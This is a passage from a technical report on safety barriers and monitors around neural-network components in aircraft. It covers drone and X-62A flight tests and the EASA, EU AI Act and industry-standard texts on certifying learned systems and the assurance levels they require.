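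The team made 12 flights in October 2022, with mannequins standing in for people, and recorded 6,993 images. On six of the flights, they deliberately broke the limits on height, speed or camera angle. They labelled 587 randomly chosen images by hand. In these images, 74% of the network's detections were correct and it found 51% of the mannequins. In the images from inside the ODD, 96% of its detections were correct and it found 87% of the mannequins.

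This is a much larger gain than the ODD monitor achieved in the runway experiment, where the accepted answers were hardly more reliable than before. Height may explain part of the difference, because a person seen from 80 m covers few pixels. The choice of flights certainly explains part of it, because half of them were deliberately outside the limits, which gave the monitor many bad images to reject. A drone on routine flights would gain less. Torens and colleagues don't report how many correct answers the filter rejected.

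Inside the ODD, the network still missed about one mannequin in eight. It processes up to 15 images per second, so a hovering drone gets many chances to find a person, but someone who blends into the concrete in one image probably does so in the next.

The position monitors also raised some alarms. They tracked the drone correctly from area to area and detected that it left its planned corridor when it flew home. A progress timer ran out while the drone was flying to one waypoint, and the drone never came close enough to the last waypoint to reset the timer.

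For the final flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens. Brightness, saturation and entropy barely changed, but the edge measure never rose above 0.01, compared with at least 0.1 on the other flights, so a simple threshold would completely separate the final flight from the others. However, a monitor using the same four properties mostly missed frosted blur in the runway experiment, so success with one kind of blur does not guarantee success with another.

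The monitors needed an unstable version of the flight-control software, so this safety barrier could itself have caused an accident if the software had failed in mid-air. The team therefore installed a second flight controller for the monitoring equipment and left the first to fly the drone.

DLR's monitors informed a human, who was also the fallback, and were not connected to the autopilot. NASA has flown small drones with a more active barrier. Ancel (2024) describes a system that runs independently of an unassured autopilot, assesses risk in flight, and carries out a contingency action either automatically or through the pilot. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024), runtime assurance enforced position and velocity limits on a neural-network controller aboard real drones that stood in for spacecraft.

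### Learned agents on the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to try out flight controls. Learned agents first flew it in December 2022. The US Air Force's *DOD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* reports 12 tests, and Trimble's *Four AI Agents Tested For First Time On X-62A* reports 17 hours with agents from four companies. According to DARPA (2023), a safety pilot was on board and the tests revealed no major problems, although the agents behaved somewhat differently than in simulation.

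The main automatic barrier is a set of "safety trips", which The Air Current, an aviation news service, says date from the late 1990s and monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disengages the experimental controls, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, says that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially" before they slowly improve. The test team left the trips unchanged when it installed the agents, so it could rely on equipment with a long record and didn't have to understand the networks.

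The recovery starts automatically, but a person has to complete it. The U.S. Air Force says its safety pilots could disengage the AI independently but never had to during the dogfights, which The Air Current dates to September 2023. That is encouraging evidence about the agents, but it doesn't show how often the automatic trips activated.

Other test teams put safeguards both inside and outside the agent. For an uncrewed aircraft, Thomas (2024) lists limiters that clip the agent's commands, trips that disable the agent if speed or height goes out of bounds, and redundant trips with which the agent disables itself. A remote pilot can also disable it at any time. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses the safety of a planned formation flight that limits the aircraft to a smaller range of speeds and manoeuvres than it can handle and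 keeps a safety pilot ready.

In autumn 2025, at least five agents flew about six more flights against simulated missiles, and the two-person crew took over whenever an agent exceeded the safety parameters, according to Aerospace America. One agent banked right and pushed the nose down in order to go left, and the crew floated in their seats. A barrier that checks limits allows such a manoeuvre if it stays within them, even if it looks odd to a pilot.

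Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that in April 2026 the school tested enhanced safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within user-set limits. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a live target in eight flights. That count measures what the agent achieved and provides little evidence about its barriers.

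### A barrier under deliberate attack

The most detailed results from the X-62A concern a barrier that guarded a human. Singletary and colleagues built Guardrails, which mixes the pilot's command with a backup command instead of switching between them:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh)

Here h measures how much room the aircraft would have left if it immediately began its backup manoeuvre, a level 180° turn. The constant β sets how early the barrier steps in. If β is 1, the backup has 5% of the control when h is 3 and 37% when h is 1. The backup has full control at the limit, where h is 0. Unlike the safety filters described earlier, this method does not require solving an optimisation problem in flight.

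In September 2024, the team flew 14 test points in five flights. The pilot tried to descend below 18,700 ft, climb above 22,700 ft, cross an invisible wall and pull more than 4 g. Guardrails prevented every breach of the altitude limits and the wall, including in a ten-minute test in which the pilot repeatedly tried to exceed several limits at once.

The measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. Guardrails had capped the commanded g-force and assumed that the aircraft would follow the command with a simple lag, but the real controls were more complicated and overshot. Singletary and colleagues still count all 14 test points as successes, and an overshoot this small is harmless when the limit has some margin. The system's mathematical guarantee did not prevent the overshoot because it applied to the model and not to the aircraft. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the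 pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, and the barrier intervened rather early near the floor.

A pilot who is trying to break the limits is a fair substitute for a bad network, since the barrier responds to a command the same way whatever the reason for it. The substitute is imperfect because a network can change its commands faster than a pilot can move a stick. The closest published test with a network is a simulation in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), which puts a related safety filter around a neural-network controller on a model of the X-62A.

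### How much the cases prove

| Case | What the barrier guards against | Automatic response | Main published result | Human behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | A pilot flying into the ground | Rolls upright and pulls up | 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved | Pilot, if conscious |
| Taxiing demonstration | Wrong position estimates from a network | Slows or halts | Kept badly trained networks safe in example runs | Not stated |
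| Collision-avoidance planner | An unsafe route from a network | Selects the backup route | Network alone failed in 2% of simulated encounters | Not stated |
| DLR drone | Images outside the ODD | Marks the answer as untrusted | Share of people found rose from 51% to 87% | Yes |
| X-62A safety trips | An agent approaching any of over 200 limits | Disengages it and stabilises the aircraft | Pilots never had to disengage the AI in the dogfights | Yes, on board |
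| Guardrails | A pilot trying to break set limits | Blends in a level turn | Completed 14 of 14 test points, with small g overshoots | Yes, on board |

None of these cases combines a learned component, an automatic recovery and a published failure rate for the barrier. The evidence is best for Auto GCAS, which backs up a human pilot, and for DLR's monitor, which did not control the aircraft.

The tests were good at exposing wrong assumptions. The g overshoots, the bobbing near the altitude limits and the differences between simulated and real agents all appeared within a few flights. Such problems affect almost every flight, so a short campaign is likely to find them.

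These flight tests are too few to show that failures are rare. A barrier that passes 14 independent tests could still have a failure rate as high as 28%, at 99% confidence. If the X-62A had no dangerous event in its first 17 hours with learned agents, the true rate could still be as high as one every 3.7 hours, at the same confidence. Such campaigns are far too short to demonstrate even the limit for a minor failure condition, one per 1,000 hours.

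Deliberately provoking the barrier yields more evidence per hour. To show that it misses fewer than one dangerous command in 100, a team would need 459 independent provocations without a miss. At three minutes each, that is 23 hours of flying, not much more than the first X-62A campaign. The tests would have to vary the weather, the aircraft's load and the type of fault, because repeating the same dive 459 times would mostly measure the same thing.

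## What do aviation regulators and standards accept?

As of December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States has a binding rule specifically for learned components on aircraft. A manufacturer must show that such a component meets the general safety rules, including the limits on failure probability, and must agree with the authority on how to show it. Regulators and industry committees have begun to write more specific texts, which differ in legal weight.

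| Text | Legal weight | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 108 | Binding law | The Act has been in force since August 2024 |
| EASA's Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 | Proposed specifications | Comments closed in March 2026; EASA still owed its responses in September |
| EASA's Concept Paper Issue 2 | Guidance | Published in March 2024 |
| EASA's Concept Paper Proposed Issue 3 | Draft guidance | Comments closed on 12 August 2026 |
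| FAA roadmap for AI safety assurance | Plan | Published in July 2024 |
| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | Industry standard | Still a draft |
| ASTM F3269-21 | Industry standard | Published in 2021 |

### Approval one project at a time

When existing rules don't cover a novel feature of an aircraft, an authority can write extra requirements for that product, called special conditions. EASA reports in its AI roadmap that it already applies its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions. It can also cite a concept paper in a Certification Review Item, which records an issue that the agency and the applicant have to settle.

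The concept papers are not binding. EASA says Issue 2 "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance", and following it does not guarantee approval. But once EASA refers to the paper in a project, the applicant has to deal with its objectives. Two manufacturers with similar networks could therefore face different monitor requirements, depending on when they applied and what they negotiated.

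### What EASA expects of a learned component

EASA classifies AI by how much authority it has, on a scale separate from the assurance levels A to E. At Level 1, AI assists a person who makes the decisions. At Level 2, it can decide and act automatically under human oversight, and at Level 3, it operates with little or no human intervention. Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper covers Levels 1 and 2.

Much of it concerns learning assurance, which replaces the missing link from requirements to code with evidence about the data, the training and the finished model. Christensen and colleagues, who built the collision-avoidance networks backed by stored table entries, single out three of its objectives:

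- LM-04 concerns generalisation, or how well the model performs on inputs that were not in its training data. Developers have to put a number on it.
- LM-10 requires them to verify the trained model against its requirements.
- IMP-11 requires the same for the version that runs on the aircraft's computer.

LM-04 is the hardest to meet. Statistical theory provides bounds on generalisation, but Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that for large networks these are still too loose to satisfy EASA. They avoid the problem by running their networks on every entry in the tables, which leaves nothing to estimate at those points. EASA's Proposed Issue 3 splits LM-04 into a bound calculated in advance and a check of the finished model, and testing every table entry satisfies the second part. A network that processes camera images has no such table, so its developers can only test it on a sample of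 images.

Valentin and colleagues reported that EASA expects developers to monitor a network's input, output and internal representation. Monitoring also continues between flights. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how they will detect worsening performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour after deployment. These questions are sensible, but the paper sets no minimum share of errors that a monitor has to catch. An applicant could cite the three monitors from the runway detection experiment under every heading, even though they missed half of the network's errors.

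Issue 2's section on safety risk mitigation, the one closest to the barriers described here, takes up two of the paper's 283 pages, compared with 38 for learning assurance. Page counts are a crude measure, particularly as the paper also covers safety assessment elsewhere and ordinary rules already apply to conventional monitors. Even so, EASA has worked out how to build a network in far more detail than how to limit the effects of its errors.

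### The AI Act and NPA 2025-07

The EU's AI Act covers many industries. Chapter III, Section 2 sets requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation law so that these requirements reach aircraft through EASA's rules. EASA therefore has a legal mandate for this work as well as its own technical programme.

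EASA has divided the resulting rulemaking task, RMT.0742, into two steps. The first is NPA 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, which EASA describes as a set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. They cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026). The second step will be a proposal applying this general framework to particular parts of aviation. Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) gave its planned date as 2026, and Ryan reported in September 2026 that it was still to come.

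The second step matters more to an aircraft manufacturer. According to the task's terms of reference, EASA intends to amend all related certification specifications, which are the requirements an aircraft has to meet.

The new specifications would affect some barriers more than others. A monitor that compares a satellite position with a surveyed map is ordinary software, so developers would still certify it under DO-178C. A monitor trained on images is AI, so it would itself have to satisfy the new specifications. This gives designers a practical reason to prefer monitors with written rules where they can find a quantity to measure.

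Ryan also notes that the proposal is for systems that assist people (Level 1) or work cooperatively with them (Level 2). It leaves out operations where no pilot can act in time and an automatic barrier has to work alone. At Level 2, a person is supposed to oversee the AI, but EASA warns in its conference paper that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and tells authorities to ask whether the expected role is realistic in abnormal operations. That role would be hard to call realistic in the taxiing example, where a pilot had 1.5 seconds to react.

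### When no human is present

Proposed Issue 3 covers Level 3 systems, whose human user "may be either remotely present, or not present during the operation" (EASA, 2026). The draft also extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge.

mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial summary of the draft's opening chapters on a personal blog, gives more detail. At Level 3A a person steps in when the system raises an alert, and at Level 3B no person is involved. For these operations EASA proposes two substitutes for continuous human supervision. Under remote oversight, somebody responds to alerts from a distance. Under delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" emulates a watchful human. Both are designed to satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires effective human oversight.

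Delegated oversight looks a lot like runtime assurance, with an independent system that monitors the AI and intervenes. If EASA keeps the idea, an automatic barrier could satisfy a legal requirement for human oversight, which would be a large change in what authorities let barriers do. Such a barrier would also be difficult to specify. A person watching an aircraft taxi might notice a fuel truck, smoke from a tyre or a marshaller waving without having a list of things to look for, while a position monitor detects only that the aircraft is too near the edge. Developers would have to decide which of the things a person might notice the system must also detect.

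Remote oversight is too slow to keep a drifting aircraft on the pavement, because the aircraft needs to recover automatically before anyone at a remote station has understood the alert. The remote operator can decide what to do once the aircraft has stopped, but shouldn't count as a safety barrier against it leaving the pavement.

Reinforcement learning changes the evidence that developers need about training. Boeing's route planner learned in a two-dimensional simulator, so there is no labelled dataset for reviewers to inspect. mefby reports that learning assurance in the draft also covers whether training scenarios are correct, complete and representative. For the planner, that would mean showing that two-dimensional encounters with a limited turn rate adequately represent the traffic a real Cessna meets.

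The same summary describes a proposed concession called net safety benefit. Certification has traditionally considered what happens when a system fails and given no credit for accidents it prevents. Under the draft, an EASA board could lower the required assurance level by one step, though not below a set floor, for an AI system that demonstrably makes operations safer. The concession would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions. A learned version of Auto GCAS might qualify, since it could save aircraft that would otherwise crash, even if it missed some cases.

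### The draft industry standard

A regulation usually states what a system must achieve, and an industry standard gives developers an accepted way to show it. For learned components, that standard is meant to be ARP6983, numbered ED-324 in Europe. A joint committee of SAE International, a US-based engineering association, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation electronics, has worked on the subject since 2019. According to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on a processor design for neural networks, authorities will probably recognise the standard as a means of compliance with the coming European rules.

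The committee presented the seventh draft of the standard at an FAA meeting in August 2025. According to the slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the standard applies to a machine-learning constituent, which is a bounded set of one or more models and the data processing needed to run them. Developers treat this set as a single unit for assurance. It can contain several hardware and software items or be part of a single item.

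This boundary partly answers Fenn and colleagues' question about where a learned component ends. Software that rescales an image for the network is part of the constituent and has the same assurance level.

The first issue of the standard has three main restrictions. The model must be trained by supervised learning, meaning on examples with known answers. It must not keep learning in service. Developers can't use the standard for a component that needs an assurance level above C. These restrictions clearly exclude some of the examples in earlier sections.

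| Learned component | Within the 2025 draft's limits? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Taxiing network such as TaxiNet | Yes, up to level C | It learns from labelled images and its weights stay fixed |
| ACAS Xu networks | Yes, up to level C | They learn to reproduce scores from a table |
| Boeing's route planner | No | It learned by reinforcement |
| Network that keeps learning behind a separate safety function | No | Its weights change in service |
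| Network developed to level A for runway alignment | No | The level is too high |

The draft also leaves out information security, so protection against fake position broadcasts is a matter for other standards.

In the slides, the committee describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". That holds only if developers measure the right performance. A network can meet its average miss rate and still miss far too many signs in glare, as the "no entry" example showed.

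The committee had hoped to publish ED-324 in June 2026 but missed that date. An SAE ballot that ended in April 2025 had produced about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited more that August. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026 and the next meeting on 7 December. Supporting information, worked use cases and an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning should follow by the end of June 2027. Even if the committee meets its new date, the first applicants will have to work without the worked use cases.

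### The FAA and the standing of ASTM F3269

The FAA's roadmap is a plan for developing assurance methods and sets no requirements. It separates AI that finishes learning before it enters service from AI that continues to learn in operation, and favours starting with lower-risk uses. The limits in the ARP6983 draft are similarly cautious, and the committee had a chance to present them at the FAA's August 2025 meeting.

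The FAA has also paid for research, including GE Aerospace's runway alignment study. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US government research report on work done between 2021 and 2024, evaluates existing verification methods and describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. Research like this can inform policy, but an applicant can't get an aircraft certified by citing it.

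ASTM F3269 is more directly useful to designers, but it doesn't specify how much certification credit the barrier should receive. It takes assurance levels as an input, usually from ARP4754A. Like other industry standards, it counts towards certification only where the authority accepts it as a means of compliance. An applicant who has followed it closely still has to persuade the authority that the monitor justifies a lower assurance level for the network.

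### A level C network in a level A function

Whether a level A function could contain a level C network, with a level A monitor and fallback around it, depends on how these texts apply together. Slow taxiing is a poor test of this because leaving the pavement at up to 30 knots is at least a major failure condition, which corresponds to level C. Unless some other effect raises the class, a level C network could steer at that speed even if the barrier did not reduce the required level.

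Steering after touchdown is a better test. A runway excursion above 60 knots is catastrophic, so the function is assigned design assurance level A. A neural network could estimate the aircraft's position on the runway from camera images. A monitor would then use satellite and inertial sensors to check the aircraft's position against a surveyed map, and hand control to a conventional fallback if the aircraft strayed.

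Several sources support this arrangement. ARP4754A already allows a complex level C function beside a level A monitor and backup. The cap in the ARP6983 draft applies to the level of the item, which is C here, even though the function it belongs to is level A. The committee also says that the draft does not change existing system-level standards. EASA's conference paper argues that assurance effort should match both the risk and the degree of reliance on the AI.

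The runway-sign classifier, in which a level C monitor supervises two level D components, is a partial precedent. Christensen and colleagues cite it as evidence that conventional processes can accommodate machine learning up to level C. But the supervised components are only one level below the monitor, and the classifier's most severe failure is far less serious than leaving a runway at high speed.

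The cap is somewhat ambiguous. According to the committee's slides, developers can't use the standard if the "outcome" of the functional hazard assessment is above item level C. That assessment judges how severe a function's failures would be, normally before designers assign levels to individual items. A strict authority could conclude that developers can't use the standard for any function whose failure would be catastrophic. But since the slides refer to items, it is more natural to read the cap as applying to the network's own level.

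Under that reading, the design has to satisfy several conditions at once.

| Condition | Can this design satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| The network reaches level C | Perhaps, but the standard for showing it is a draft |
| The monitor detects every failure condition of the network | In principle, if failure means straying towards the edge and the position sensors are good enough |
| The network can't disable the monitor | Yes, with separate computers and power |
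| The monitor and fallback reach level A | Yes, with conventional software; the cap excludes learned versions |
| Designers have not already taken credit for another barrier | Yes, if they plan for it from the start |
| The fallback keeps the aircraft on the runway | Only if it can steer |

The last condition causes the most trouble. Braking worked as a fallback for a slowly taxiing aircraft, but stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. An aircraft that brakes at 2.5 m/s² from 120 knots needs about 25 seconds and 760 m to stop. If it points 2° off the centreline while braking, it moves 27 m sideways, but the edge of a 45 m wide runway is only 22.5 m from the centreline. As in the runway alignment study, disconnecting the network and announcing a failure would not be enough.

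The fallback therefore has to steer the aircraft along the centreline without the network. A conventional system might do that with satellite and inertial data, but if it meets level A, it could steer all the time. Designers then need another reason to include the network, such as smoother control.

An obvious reason to install the network would be to keep steering when satellite guidance fails, but the monitor and the fallback both depend on that guidance. Inertial sensors could keep both working for a short time, after which the network would be steering without either. A level A position source independent of both the camera and the satellites would solve this, but it would also remove most of the need for the camera.

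So the texts don't forbid the design, and it would make sense for some functions, such as choosing a route around traffic, where a trusted fallback can be safe without being as efficient as the network. In high-speed steering, however, the fallback needs to be nearly as good as the component it replaces.

### What authorities have been asked to certify

EASA's projects so far are mostly less ambitious than this. In October 2024, its AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said the agency had a framework that would allow it to certify a first Level 1 system in 2025 (reported in Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). Issue 2 includes a use case on automatic taxiing from a partnership with Boeing, and another on visual landing guidance from one with the Swiss company Daedalean. These partnerships let EASA try out its objectives on real designs, but they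 are not approvals.

Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, presents a wider range of uses, including visual traffic detection, runway incursion detection and detecting obstacles on a drone's delivery pad. Traffic detection is a natural candidate for early certification because a camera system that points out other aircraft adds to the pilot's own lookout. If it misses an aircraft, the pilot is about as well off as they would be without it, provided they still look outside as often. False alerts are a nuisance and can distract the pilot, but the system doesn't move the controls.

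EASA's September 2026 conference paper describes assistance to aircrew as an area where AI is "already being explored". It lists the agency's recent publications and research but mentions no completed approval of an airborne learned system. EASA would probably have told other authorities about a first certificate, so the omission suggests that the 2025 expectation was optimistic, though it doesn't prove that no approval exists.

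The systems developers are now promoting also keep the pilot in charge. Ryan describes a cockpit aid from Kairós Aeroespacial, one of ten finalists in an EASA competition, that helps crews compare options. Kairós says the pilot "remains the decision-maker". Certifying such a product would give everyone involved useful experience, but it would provide little evidence about automatic barriers because the pilot would still be the main barrier.

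### Is the level C cap too strict or too lax?

The committee defends the cap as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. The cap depends on the technology and the severity of failure, but not on how much developers have proved about a network, so the argument that it is too strict is strongest for networks whose answers they can check completely. The collision-avoidance hybrid that Christensen and colleagues built never disagrees with its tables at their grid points. If its network needed a level above C, the draft would still exclude it, along with a camera network with two million weights and an unknown error rate.

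It also leaves a gap at level B. A learned component for a hazardous function would need either a barrier that justifies a lower level or something like EASA's net safety benefit, which could in principle lower the level to C. Either way, approval would depend on an argument outside the standard.

Others would object that even level C is too lenient. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, holds that AI systems must be open to scrutiny and that an "AI" label does not justify less control or understanding. In comments reported in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it says systems are unsuitable if nobody can understand or track their processing. The association was responding to EASA's proposal, not to the cap, but its principle would also exclude most camera networks at level C, because their weights can't be traced to requirements.

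The measurements support the association's position on cameras. No vision network described here has come close to the 460,000 failure-free hours needed to show the level C failure rate by testing alone. The networks' monitors don't make up for this missing evidence unless they have a separate way to measure the relevant quantity.

A single cap is easy to apply while authorities have little experience, and a mistake at level C does less harm than one at level A. But the cap ignores how strong the evidence for each system is. A later issue of the standard could allow higher levels where developers have checked every possible input, as they can for a finite table. This would let the collision-avoidance networks qualify for levels above C. The standard could also require an independent barrier even at level C where developers can test only a sample of inputs, as with a camera network.
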